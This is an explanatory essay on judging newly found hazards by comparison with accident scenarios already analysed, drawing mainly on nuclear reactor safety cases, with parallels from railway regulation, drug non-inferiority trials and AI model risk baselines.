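# Judging new risks by comparison with accident scenarios already analysed

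## What a bounding comparison is and why analysts use it

A bounding comparison is an argument that a newly found hazard is acceptable because an accident already analysed is at least as severe in every respect that matters. Engineers use it widely in nuclear power. A plant's owner has to show the regulator how the reactor would behave in a long list of accidents, and inspectors sometimes find a possible failure that isn't on the list. If the new failure is milder than one already listed, the owner can use the existing analysis instead of doing a new one, though it can be hard to establish that the failure is milder.

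In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio found by chance a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core and its pressurised cooling water. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gives the cavity's area as 20 to 30 square inches. Leaking water containing boric acid had corroded all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, down to a thin stainless steel lining. A U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspection team noted that the lining was now holding back the reactor's pressure, although its designers had not relied on it to do so.

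If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out through the lid. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* explains that the accidents such plants had to plan for did not explicitly include a lid failing from corrosion. The agency called such a failure unacceptable but concluded that the consequences would have stayed within regulatory limits. It described how plants treat a similar accident, in which a control rod assembly shoots out through the lid and leaves a hole. They analyse only the first part of that accident, because their analyses of larger breaks in the coolant piping already bound the long recovery. The same reasoning applies to a hole made by acid, because emergency pumps that can replace the water lost through a larger break can also replace the water lost through this hole.

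That argument is part of the plant's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The evidence consists largely of scenarios, which are sequences from an initiating event (the lining bursts), through the success or failure of safeguards (whether the pumps start), to a consequence (whether the core stays covered or melts). A safeguard is any barrier, device, procedure or human action that prevents an accident or limits its harm.

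The large pipe break is the reference scenario here, the analysed accident with which the analyst compares the new hazard. It is also a design basis accident, which the plant must be designed to withstand within set limits. U.S. rules require an emergency cooling system big enough for a complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling circuit, though the NRC describes that break as extremely unlikely. The reference is deliberately severe so that it can cover many lesser accidents. The conditions and consequences that the assessed scenarios together cover make up the analysed range, which engineers often call the envelope.

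### Why nobody analyses every scenario

A reactor has thousands of safety components. Even a hundred components that each either work or fail have about 10^30 possible combinations, not counting differences in reactor power or operator actions. Analysts therefore group accidents and use one to represent each group.

The NRC's guidance for new plants, *Transient and Accident Analyses*, sets out the procedure. Applicants group initiating events by physical effect, such as a fall in coolant flow or a loss of coolant, and then by whether they expect the event during the plant's life or only postulate it. Within each group they look for the limiting case, the event that places the greatest demand on a given safeguard. Only the limiting case needs a full numerical analysis; for the others, a qualitative explanation with a reference to the limiting case is enough. The full analysis starts from the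 most adverse conditions in the permitted operating range and assumes the most damaging single failure in the protection systems, so that its result also holds for the milder events in the group.

The guidance acknowledges that one accident in a group may produce the highest pressure in the coolant system while another leaves the core with the smallest cooling margin or causes the largest off-site dose. Analysts therefore need to specify which of these measures they are using before they can identify the worst accident in the group.

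The largest break is the limiting case for the amount of replacement water needed, but a much smaller break can cause more wear on the pumps. In an event report to the NRC, one plant described breaks with an area of only 0.0021 to 0.0045 square feet, well under one square inch. If operators relied on safety-grade equipment alone, the reactor's pressure could repeatedly rise again after such a break, and these pressure cycles, which nobody had analysed, could damage the high-pressure injection pumps.

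### From the maximum credible accident to probabilities

The earliest American answer to reactor accidents was distance. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee, which proposed an exclusion zone around each reactor of radius

$$R = 0.01\sqrt{P}$$

with $R$ in miles and $P$ the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor at the Hanford weapons site in Washington state needed five miles. The rule required no scenarios at all, but it proved unworkable even on a site as isolated as Hanford, according to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*.

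The AEC relied on imagined accidents. Designers postulated a set of "credible" events and added whatever features the plant needed to survive them. Credible events included loss of outside electricity but not a meteor strike. Regulators first called these events "maximum credible accidents" and later "design basis accidents". The earlier term implied that nothing worse was believable, whereas the later one means only that engineers designed the plant for these accidents.

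Whether an accident was credible was a matter of judgement, and attempts to put numbers on it went badly. WASH-740, a 1957 study, estimated 3,400 deaths if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the accompanying probability, around one in a million per reactor-year, came from a poll of experts. When the AEC had the study updated in the mid-1960s, one contractor's figures implied that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second method gave between 10^-8 and 10^-16 per reactor-year, and the AEC published neither result.

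The bound no longer held once reactors became larger. In 1966, reviewers of two large new plants realised that a melted core might have enough energy to get through the vessel and breach the containment building. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that engineers had until then counted on containment in every case, so the consequence of even the worst accident was zero. Afterwards they had to admit that a severe accident was possible and argue that it was too improbable to matter, rather than that it would have no consequences.

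Others criticized the choice of accidents. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, found regulation by design basis accidents arbitrary and proposed in 1967 to consider a whole range of events, each with its probability and consequence. The manufacturer General Electric argued that the design basis accidents left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to attempt the full calculation of probabilities and consequences. His team used fault trees, diagrams that combine the failure probabilities of individual parts into a probability for a whole system. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400.

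WASH-1400 was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants, an attempt to list what can go wrong, how likely each scenario is and what would follow. Critics found flawed calculations and incomplete data, and the NRC partly disowned it in 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC notes that WASH-1400 had identified small coolant losses and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and that both occurred in the accident. This supports listing scenarios systematically rather than picking a few severe ones. Regulators still use the severe scenarios, but now consider probabilities alongside them.

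### Three claims inside one argument

When an analyst says that an old accident "covers" a new hazard, the word may carry any of three claims:

- the new hazard's consequences are no worse;
- its frequency is no higher;
- the same safeguards stop it.

People often run these together, although they need different evidence. A second discovery, a year after Davis-Besse, shows them coming apart.

In April 2003, staff at the South Texas Project found a residue about the size of half an aspirin tablet around two of the 58 instrument nozzles in the bottom of a reactor vessel. The operator, STP Nuclear Operating Company, argued for restarting in *Additional Information Regarding STP's Commitment to Investigate and Repair Bottom Mounted Instrumentation* (2003), on the grounds that a nozzle break leading to loss of coolant was "not a credible event". The cracks ran lengthwise, and the longest measured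 a little over 1¼ inches. By the company's analysis, such a crack would have to exceed 5.4 inches before the safety margin fell to a factor of three. No crack ran around a nozzle, which is the kind that could sever it, and leaks would show long before a break. These points all concern how likely a break was and don't address what would happen if a nozzle did break.

The comparison also depends on knowing what caused the cracks, which the company was still investigating. Mitchell (2003), in *South Texas Project Unit 1 Bottom Mounted Instrumentation Nozzle Leakage Issue*, gave the NRC staff's view that the risk from the cracks as found was minimal, but that the risk across American reactors of this type could be significant if the same mechanism could produce large cracks running around the nozzles.

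In a bulletin to plant owners, the regulator, the NRC (2003), stated that existing safety systems could cope even with a gross rupture of a bottom nozzle. It added that the systems would have to run for an extended period and that a large leak would complicate longer-term efforts to stabilise the plant. Comparing only the size of the hole would therefore have missed the different demands on the same safeguards.

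The conclusion about consequences at Davis-Besse assumed that emergency cooling would work. In July 2003, as the advocacy group Public Citizen pointed out, the NRC issued a preliminary finding of serious defects in that system. The hole was still smaller than the reference break, but the pumps were less likely to perform as the reference analysis assumed. In a precursor analysis, which estimates how close a condition came to causing an accident, the NRC accounted for both problems by raising the probability of a break and, for the same period, the probability that the sump supplying recirculated water would fail.

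Frequency claims can also overlook common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards meant to back each other up. Wellock reports that in the dispute over whether a reactor might fail to shut down when needed, General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while AEC staff put the unreliability of shutdown systems at about one in 1,000. E. P. Epler, a consultant, also arrived at roughly one in 1,000, allowing for causes such as an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

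### When the old scale stops working

Sometimes the accident analysis used for comparison is itself incomplete. In May 1975 the owner of the North Anna plant in Virginia told the NRC that the designers of its reactor vessel supports had not considered the load from a coolant pipe breaking where it joins the vessel. The NRC's *Asymmetric Blowdown Loads on Reactor Primary Coolant Systems* explains that such a break briefly creates a pressure difference between one side of the vessel and the other, both inside it and in the cavity around it, which can put a significant load on the supports.

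Measured by break size, this accident is no worse than the same pipe breaking further along, because no more water escapes for the pumps to replace. But it also puts a sideways load on a support, which extra pumping cannot relieve. This is a change in kind, meaning a difference in the mechanism, the safeguards involved or the type of harm that stops the old scale from indicating a hazard's risk. Westinghouse, the reactor's manufacturer, recognised the load only once it had more detailed computer models, and the NRC decided that the problem concerned every pressurised water reactor.

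In 1984 the NRC accepted that, under two conditions, a group of Westinghouse plants did not have to be designed for these loads from complete breaks in the main coolant loops. The supporting reports dealt with eliminating the postulated breaks themselves. The case now rested on the break being too unlikely to design for, and nobody had found an older accident that was worse for the supports.

### What the method saves and what it can cost

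Analysts use bounding comparisons because analysing a new hazard from scratch takes so much work. If an owner can point to an analysis that has already been reviewed, the owner and the regulator don't have to argue over a new set of models and assumptions. They only have to settle whether the new hazard is really no worse than the accident already analysed. Grouping similar accidents also lets a regulator hold them to the same criteria.

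A bounding comparison can tempt analysts to stop looking. Hawkins lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms of safety cases, since people start by presuming that the system is safe and then collect support for it. Bounding comparisons seem especially vulnerable to this bias because the analyst can choose the reference scenario after seeing the hazard. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a safety case is no substitute for building the scenarios. Research can be neglected too. After an AEC task force endorsed emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible, the agency moved its research away from the behaviour of molten cores. An industry body thought such research unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur."

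The evidence on when to trust these comparisons is scattered across formal reasoning about what "at least as severe" requires, regulators' rules, court disputes over deliberate attacks, statistics from past operation, natural events that resemble the feared one, and investigations of accidents that earlier analyses had supposedly covered. The newest evidence comes from AI developers, who now argue that a new model is safe enough because an earlier one was.

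## The conditions a valid comparison must meet

To call one accident at least as severe as another, an analyst needs a definition of what is being compared. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, supplied one that risk analysts still use. On their account a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The answers form a table with one line per scenario, and the risk is the whole table:

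$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \qquad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Here $s_i$ describes a scenario, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ measures the damage.

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because that equates a rare disaster with a frequent small mishap. They kept the two quantities separate by drawing a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. The curves for two designs can cross if one is more prone to small accidents and the other to large ones, and then neither has the higher risk at every level of damage.

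Two hazards can't always be ranked by severity. A bounding comparison requires a reference scenario that is at least as bad as the new hazard in every respect.

A valid comparison also needs the right kind of reference scenario. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that an entry such as "pipe break" stands for a category of breaks, each with slightly different damage, so someone has to choose one break to represent the category. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish between a scenario that represents a set of likely accidents, the worst scenario that is physically possible, and the worst that people find believable. A representative scenario is useful for planning but can't serve as an upper bound, because some accidents in its category are worse.

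### Four conditions

Suppose that analysts have studied a reference scenario $r$ and that somebody then finds a new hazard $n$. Let $d_j$ be the demand on safeguard $j$, for example the flow that a pump must supply or the load that a support must carry. The reference scenario bounds the new hazard if four conditions hold:

- Demand: the new hazard demands no more of any safeguard, so $d_j^n \le d_j^r$ for every $j$.
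- Harm: at equal demand, and with the same safeguards working, the new hazard does no more harm on any measure.
- Availability: the safeguards are as likely to work against the new hazard as against the reference scenario, both singly and together.
- Steadiness: harm never falls when demand rises.

Writing $H_k$ for the harm on measure $k$ as a function of the demands, the argument is then a single line:

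$$H_k^n(d^n) \;\le\; H_k^r(d^n) \;\le\; H_k^r(d^r)$$

The left-hand inequality is the harm condition. The right-hand one combines the demand and steadiness conditions, since the new hazard's demand is no greater than the reference scenario's and lower demand never leads to more harm. Because of the availability condition, the analyst can repeat these inequalities for every combination of working and broken safeguards, with the same probabilities on both sides. The analyst can therefore conclude that the new hazard, if it occurs, is no worse than the reference scenario, without calculating its effects.

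The harm condition includes the words "at equal demand" because an analyst who simply assumed that the new hazard does less harm would be assuming the conclusion.

### What fails when a condition is missing

The demand condition covers every safeguard, including those that the reference scenario never tested. At North Anna, the neglected demand was the sideways load on the vessel supports. If the reference scenario places no demand on a safeguard, any demand from the new hazard exceeds the reference. A change in kind appears in the formal argument as a demand from the new hazard that is either zero in the old analysis or missing from it.

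Missing scenarios are hard to notice. Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* objected that any list of scenarios is finite while reality is not, and they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a line to the table for "other" scenarios. Analysts would estimate the probability of these scenarios from the fact that none had yet happened, although it is difficult to determine statistically how much such a record can prove. A newly found hazard has often belonged to this "other" category until its discovery. Even if a bounding comparison shows that an analysed scenario already covers the hazard, the discovery is some evidence that the list was less complete than people believed.

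Harm needs more than one measure when there is more than one type of damage. Kaplan and Garrick used the example of a train that carries spent nuclear fuel for 1,000 miles. They described its risk with a two-way table of the probability that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation. An accident that gives 10,000 people a slight dose has no natural ranking against one that gives a single person a lethal dose, so neither can serve as an upper limit for the other.

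Some risk estimates don't measure harm. Touzet and colleagues complain that most published AI risk estimates are scores for what a model can do. They regard these scores as inputs to a risk calculation, because harm also depends on who uses the model, against whom and by what route. Two models with equal scores may therefore differ in risk.

The availability condition fails when the hazard damages the safeguards against it. For example, if each of two pumps independently fails once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000. Suppose a new hazard, a flood, needs only half the pumping of the reference scenario but drowns both pumps one time in 100. The chance of having no working pump is then about a hundred times higher. Because of such common-cause failures, the condition has to cover the safeguards together as well as individually.

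Steadiness, the condition that a larger fault does more harm than a smaller one, may be the easiest for engineers to take for granted. It can fail when a safety device responds only to large faults. Suppose a valve closes automatically when a leak exceeds 50 litres a minute. A leak of 100 litres a minute runs for five minutes before the valve stops it, and loses 500 litres. A leak of 40 litres a minute never triggers the valve, runs unnoticed for ten hours and loses 24,000 litres. The small pipe breaks that threatened a reactor's injection pumps were a real case of a smaller fault being worse than a larger one.

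### Values that are safe separately and dangerous together

A subtler mistake is to take part of the bound from one reference scenario and part from another. Consider a seal that fails when

$$\frac{\text{pressure}}{10} + \frac{\text{temperature}}{200} > 1$$

with pressure in bar and temperature in degrees Celsius. The engineers don't know this formula and have only two tests. At 8 bar and 30 degrees the sum is 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95, and the seal holds. At 2 bar and 150 degrees it is 0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95, and the seal holds again. They record that it has survived pressures up to 8 bar and temperatures up to 150 degrees.

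A new hazard would expose the seal to 7 bar and 120 degrees. Both values lie inside the ranges tested, but the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 = 1.30, so the seal would fail. Neither test was a valid reference scenario, because one was run at a much lower temperature than the new hazard and the other at a much lower pressure.

The engineers needed to test the seal at 8 bar and 150 degrees together. If steadiness holds, a seal that survives that test will also survive every milder combination. This seal would have failed, with a sum of 1.55, and the engineers would have learned that their analysed range was smaller than the two separate limits suggested.

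A seal that passes tests at two points can still fail between them. Halfway between the two tested points, at 5 bar and 90 degrees, this seal has a sum of 0.95 and holds. But a different seal might fail when pressure multiplied by temperature exceeds 400. It would pass the same two tests, where the products are 240 and 300, but fail at the halfway point, where the product is 450. To infer from the tests whether a seal will hold between the tested points, engineers have to know something about how it fails.

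European railway law deals with some of these problems. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lets a company justify a change to a railway by comparison with a "reference system", meaning an existing system with a proven safety record. The reference system must have similar functions and interfaces and operate under similar operational and environmental conditions. It must also still qualify for approval, which stops a company from using an obsolete system as its standard. If the new system deviates from the reference system, the company must show by some other means that the new one is at least as safe, or add safety measures for the deviations. The regulation, as amended in 2015, also recognises the seal's problem, because its definition of a systematic failure includes one that recurs under "some particular combination of inputs".

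"Similar" is a weaker condition than "no more demanding", so the rule on deviations has to compensate, but it can do so only for deviations that somebody has identified. A company that relies on a reference system may limit its search for hazards to checking that the system is relevant and listing the ways in which its own differs. This saves effort, but a difference that looks harmless by itself may matter in combination with another.

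Hazards can also combine across systems. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe how a malicious user could use two AI models with slightly different strengths together to do more harm than either would allow alone. Comparing each model separately with an accepted one would miss the combined risk.

### A less severe hazard can still carry more risk

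A comparison that meets all four conditions limits only how bad the new hazard could be if it occurs, not how often it occurs.

An analyst who compares only consequences can wrongly conclude that a reference accident covers a new hazard. For example, a reference accident that would kill 100 people and happens once in a million years causes an average of 0.0001 deaths a year. A new hazard that would kill only 50 people but happens once in 10,000 years, 100 times as often, causes an average of 0.005 deaths a year. That is 50 times the risk of the reference accident.

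Kaplan and Garrick's curve shows the change more fully than the average does. The yearly probability of an accident with at least 100 deaths is still one in a million, but the probability of one with at least 50 deaths has risen from one in a million to about one in 10,000. The claim about the worst outcome therefore remains true. It may satisfy a regulator who cares only whether emergency services could cope with the largest accident, but it should not satisfy anyone who cares about the expected number of deaths.

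A limit on frequency doesn't fully solve the problem, because the risk from a new hazard adds to the risk from the reference accident. If the new hazard has exactly the same harm and frequency, it passes every test of being "no worse", but the plant now carries twice the risk. The European Commission guards against this for small risks. Railway companies may set aside hazards whose risk is too small to justify further safety measures, but they must take care that these hazards together stay below a defined share of the overall risk.

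### Small increases accumulate

An analyst will often say that a new hazard is "only slightly worse" than the reference. This sounds like a minor relaxation of "no worse", but the two phrases behave differently when somebody uses them repeatedly. If B is no worse than A, and C is no worse than B, then C is no worse than A, however long the chain. "Only 5% worse" has no such property. Ten changes, each 5% riskier than the one before, give

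$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

an increase of 63%. After fifteen the risk has more than doubled. Every reviewer along the way approved a difference of 5%.

A percentage increase also doesn't show how much harm is at stake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

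Medical researchers call this problem "biocreep". It arises from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment falls short of the standard one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. If a slightly worse drug passes and becomes the standard for the next trial, the drug after that can be slightly worse again. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined how well the margins in 174 such trials guarded against this decline. For each trial, they simulated 10,000 trials of the same size and counted how many of the treatments that passed were worse than the standard. In their middle scenario, which assumed that 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard, 56% of the treatments that passed were worse for the median trial.

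That number depends heavily on the assumed 69%. When Gladstone and Vach assumed that half of new treatments were worse, an average of 36% of those that passed were worse. The trials filtered out some of the worse treatments in every scenario. But in the middle scenario, nearly two thirds of the trials had margins so wide that a treatment that passed was more likely than not to be worse.

Poor measurement adds to the problem because it tends to hide differences. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if only 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment as non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Any comparison that aims to show no difference carries the same risk, because a careless test can make different systems look similar.

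One remedy is to keep comparing with the original standard. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the permitted margin at least partly on the older trials that compared the reference drug with a placebo. The railway regulation has a related rule called "additionality". When a company decides whether a change is significant, it must consider that change together with all recent safety-related changes that it had judged not significant. However, a new system has less in common with an older baseline, so the comparison needs more assumptions.

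AI developers face the same choice when they assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If the baseline moves up with each release, every model can look safe beside its predecessors while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, with some comparing against human performance, some against their own previous model and some against a competitor's. European transport regulation has a stricter principle, that a new system must be "globally at least as good" as the existing state of the art. Applied without any tolerance, that rule would prevent risk from rising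 from one system to the next.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

In practice, an analyst only believes that these conditions hold, and may be wrong. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that this is especially true for AI, where analysts usually infer "no worse than baseline" from test results rather than deduce it from a known design.

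Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such doubt does to a very small estimate of risk. Let $u$ be the chance that the safety argument is unsound. Let $q_s$ be the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and $q_u$ the chance if it is unsound. The total probability of catastrophe, $P$, is the sum over the two cases, each weighted by how likely it is:

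$$P = (1-u)\,q_s + u\,q_u$$

A safety report supplies only $q_s$, the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose that this is one in a billion. Suppose also that arguments of this quality turn out to be unsound once in 1,000 times, and that if this one is unsound the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. Then

$$P = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

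The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

Many bounding comparisons give no probability and only state that an earlier analysis covers the hazard. This amounts to setting $q_s$ to zero, which makes the second term the entire risk.

Ord and colleagues sort the possible mistakes into three kinds, with an example of each. A calculation can be wrong, as when a mismatch between metric and imperial units led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999. A model can leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb ignored the contribution of one form of lithium and got 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The background theory can also be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age came out far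 too low because nobody then knew about radioactive heat. For a bounding comparison, a false belief about one of the four conditions would usually be a mistake in the model.

Ord and colleagues argue that even a crude value for the probability that an argument is unsound is enough to change the conclusion. They are responding to the objection that nobody knows this probability, so a corrected estimate based on an invented value may be no better than the original. The table keeps the report's figure at one in a billion and varies the two uncertain numbers.

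| Chance that the argument is unsound | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Total risk | Multiple of the report's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 90 million | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 900 million | 1.1 |

The report's figure is roughly right only in the last row. Defending it would require showing that both numbers are extraordinarily small, but the available evidence suggests that the chance of an unsound argument is not. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction catches only serious and visible errors, so the true rate of flaws should be higher, although safety analyses may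 be more reliable than medical papers.

The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. One safety argument for a particle collider needed about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being unsound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calculates that, to be 95% confident in a claim that rests on seven independent components, an assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each of them.

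The chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound is harder to estimate, and here the objection still partly holds. Ord and colleagues admit that there is very little evidence to base an estimate on. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* offers the useful principle that when an argument fails, belief should move back towards what it was before anyone made the argument. If a model that gave a candidate a near-certain win turns out to be broken, we should go back to treating the election as roughly even. But a player in a lottery with a billion players had a one-in-a-billion chance of winning to begin with, so a flaw in the reasoning barely changes the estimate.

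The size of the correction therefore depends on how worrying the hazard looked beforehand. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. There is no plausible mechanism, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Engineers seldom apply bounding comparisons to hazards like that. Usually somebody has found a corroded lid or a cracked nozzle and can describe how it would lead to harm, so the risk estimate could rise if the comparison fails.

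Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) address the same difficulty in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*. They accept that experts can't give accurate confidence levels and that software can easily turn several rough guesses into a meaningless figure like 73.3662625%. They use the guesses only as starting points and look at how much the overall confidence falls when they cast doubt on one piece of evidence.

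A second argument can reduce the risk of a mistake considerably. If two independent arguments are each unsound once in 1,000 times, both are unsound once in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But this only works if the arguments are independent. Hobbs and colleagues wrote their paper after finding that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that used it. In a trial safety case for a train control system, their program flagged a reviewer who had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had approved almost all of the verification reports, and doubting her work cut confidence in the main safety claim by about 68%. Similarly, a bounding comparison and a new calculation may seem to support a plant's safety independently when both rely on the same computer model.

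### Questions that separate degree from kind

If a new hazard differs from the reference scenario only in degree, better measurements can settle whether the comparison holds. If it differs in kind, analysts have to study it directly, because more precise measurements on the old scale won't help. Five questions help to distinguish these cases. A "no" to any of them means only that analysts can't use the old scale to rule out that the new hazard is worse.

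1. Does the new hazard cause harm by the same mechanism as the reference scenario?
2. Does it meet the same safeguards, and make the same type of demand on each?
3. Would those safeguards be as likely to work, or could the hazard itself disable one or several of them?
4. Did the reference analysis measure every type of harm that the new hazard could do?
5. Does harm rise steadily with demand across the whole range between the two, including combinations of conditions that nobody has tested together?

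## How nuclear regulators sort new hazards against analysed accidents

American nuclear regulation has the most detailed written procedure for deciding whether a hazard falls within the range already analysed. Before a plant starts up, its owner sets out the accident analyses in a safety analysis report. Once the plant is running, the owner checks proposed changes against that report. If a change stays within what the report analysed, the owner can usually make it without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

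### Sorting accidents by type and frequency

The NRC's *Introduction* (2007) to the accident chapter of its Standard Review Plan, the manual its reviewers follow, sorts accidents into seven types by their effect on the plant. The steam system may take too much heat from the reactor, or too little. The flow of coolant may drop, or the nuclear reaction may speed up or become uneven. The reactor may end up with too much coolant or too little, or some other part of the plant may release radioactive material. The cause doesn't affect the type, so a jammed valve and a broken pump belong together if both leave the reactor with too little cooling.

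Each event also belongs to a frequency class. "Anticipated operational occurrences" are events expected at least once in a plant's life, such as a loss of outside power, a minor leak or a single operator error. "Postulated accidents", such as the complete rupture of the largest coolant pipe, are not expected at all. The limits are much stricter for the common events, in which the coolant pressure must stay below 110% of its design value and the metal cladding around the fuel must remain intact. In a postulated accident, some fuel failure is allowed as long as the radiation dose outside the plant stays within federal guidelines. The NRC wants the product of frequency and consequence to be roughly the same for every event.

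The frequency classes restrict which reference scenarios an owner can use. Suppose a common event would damage 1% of the fuel, and the safety report contains a rare accident that damages 5%. The owner can't use the rare accident to show that the common event is acceptable, because common events aren't allowed to damage any fuel. The NRC regards comparisons between common events of the same type as easy to justify, but an owner who compares a common event of one type with a rare accident of another has to give more justification.

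A single event can need more than one limiting case. When a plant's turbine trips, it stops taking steam and heat builds up in the reactor. An analyst may run this event once with assumptions that maximise the coolant pressure, and again with assumptions that minimise the fuel's margin before its surface overheats. The first run would typically assume that the pressure-relief equipment fails, but in the second it is more pessimistic to assume that the equipment works, because water boils more easily at lower pressure. So "the turbine trip analysis" is not specific enough to serve as a reference scenario.

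### The worst pipe break need not be the largest

Loss-of-coolant accidents cannot be ranked by the size of the break alone, because a reactor has different pumps for different pressures. High-pressure pumps can inject a modest flow at any time, while low-pressure pumps can inject far more, but only after the pressure in the reactor has fallen. A large break brings the pressure down within seconds. After a medium break, the pressure may stay too high for the low-pressure pumps while water leaks out faster than the high-pressure pumps can replace it.

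As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the high-pressure pumps supply 50 kilograms of water a second, and the low-pressure pumps can replace any leak once they start. Until then, the net loss per second is the leak rate minus 50 kilograms, and the total is that figure multiplied by the time until the low-pressure pumps can start.

| Break | Leak rate | Time until low-pressure pumps can start | Net loss by then |
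|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 kg/s | not needed | none |
| Medium | 120 kg/s | 20 minutes | 84 tonnes |
| Large | 3,000 kg/s | 15 seconds | 44 tonnes |

The medium break is the limiting case for water loss. An owner who had calculated only the small and large breaks would have put the greatest possible loss at 44 tonnes and assumed that this covered every size in between. The steadiness condition fails here because the size of the break determines which safeguard can respond.

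Real calculations also have to follow steam, pressure and fuel temperature, and the federal rule on emergency cooling requires owners to analyse enough break sizes and locations to be sure they have found the most severe. The results must show that the cladding gets no hotter than 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and that oxidation consumes no more than 17% of its thickness. The reaction between hot cladding and water must produce no more than 1% of the hydrogen that it could in theory. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last.

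Different breaks can come closest to different limits. Oxidation builds up gradually, so a break that keeps the fuel fairly hot for a long time may come closer to the oxidation limit than one with a higher but shorter temperature peak. A large break may put the most pressure on the containment building because it releases energy fastest. The owner therefore has to compare any newly found leak path with the limiting break for each safeguard and each limit, and these may be three or four different breaks.

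### Where the list of accidents comes from

This sorting starts from a list of accidents, and the earliest lists were improvised. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) quotes the physicist Edward Teller, first chairman of the AEC's Reactor Safeguards Committee, on how the committee reviewed reactors. It asked each reactor's planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design against it. The members then tried to think of a worse accident that was still plausible, and if they could, they rejected the analysis. Clifford Beck of the AEC's regulatory staff admitted in 1959 that "it is never entirely assured that all potential accidents have been examined".

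Regulators then drew up standard lists of accidents, which save each applicant from starting again and let reviewers treat plants alike. The AEC published examples of accidents for safety reports in 1966, and the first Standard Review Plan came out in 1975. A 2023 draft revision of the plan keeps the sorting of accidents by frequency and type.

For new designs, though, the NRC now recommends starting with a blank sheet of paper rather than a ready-made list of events. It warns that people who work from a list carry over old assumptions about how a plant behaves, and tend to discuss which listed events apply to their design instead of looking for missing ones. It recommends a team of at least three people to consider every source of radioactive material in the plant, not just the core. The NRC's outside advisers on reactor safety had asked for this approach for several years. One of their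 suggestions was to ask, "how could I make this system fail?"

When owners of operating plants make changes, they start from the accidents in the safety report and check whether anything new falls within them. The NRC wants designers of new plants to avoid this approach. Owners use it because they make many small changes and can't redo the whole search for accidents each time. But if the original list lacks an accident, comparing changes with the list is unlikely to reveal it.

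### When an owner may make a change without approval

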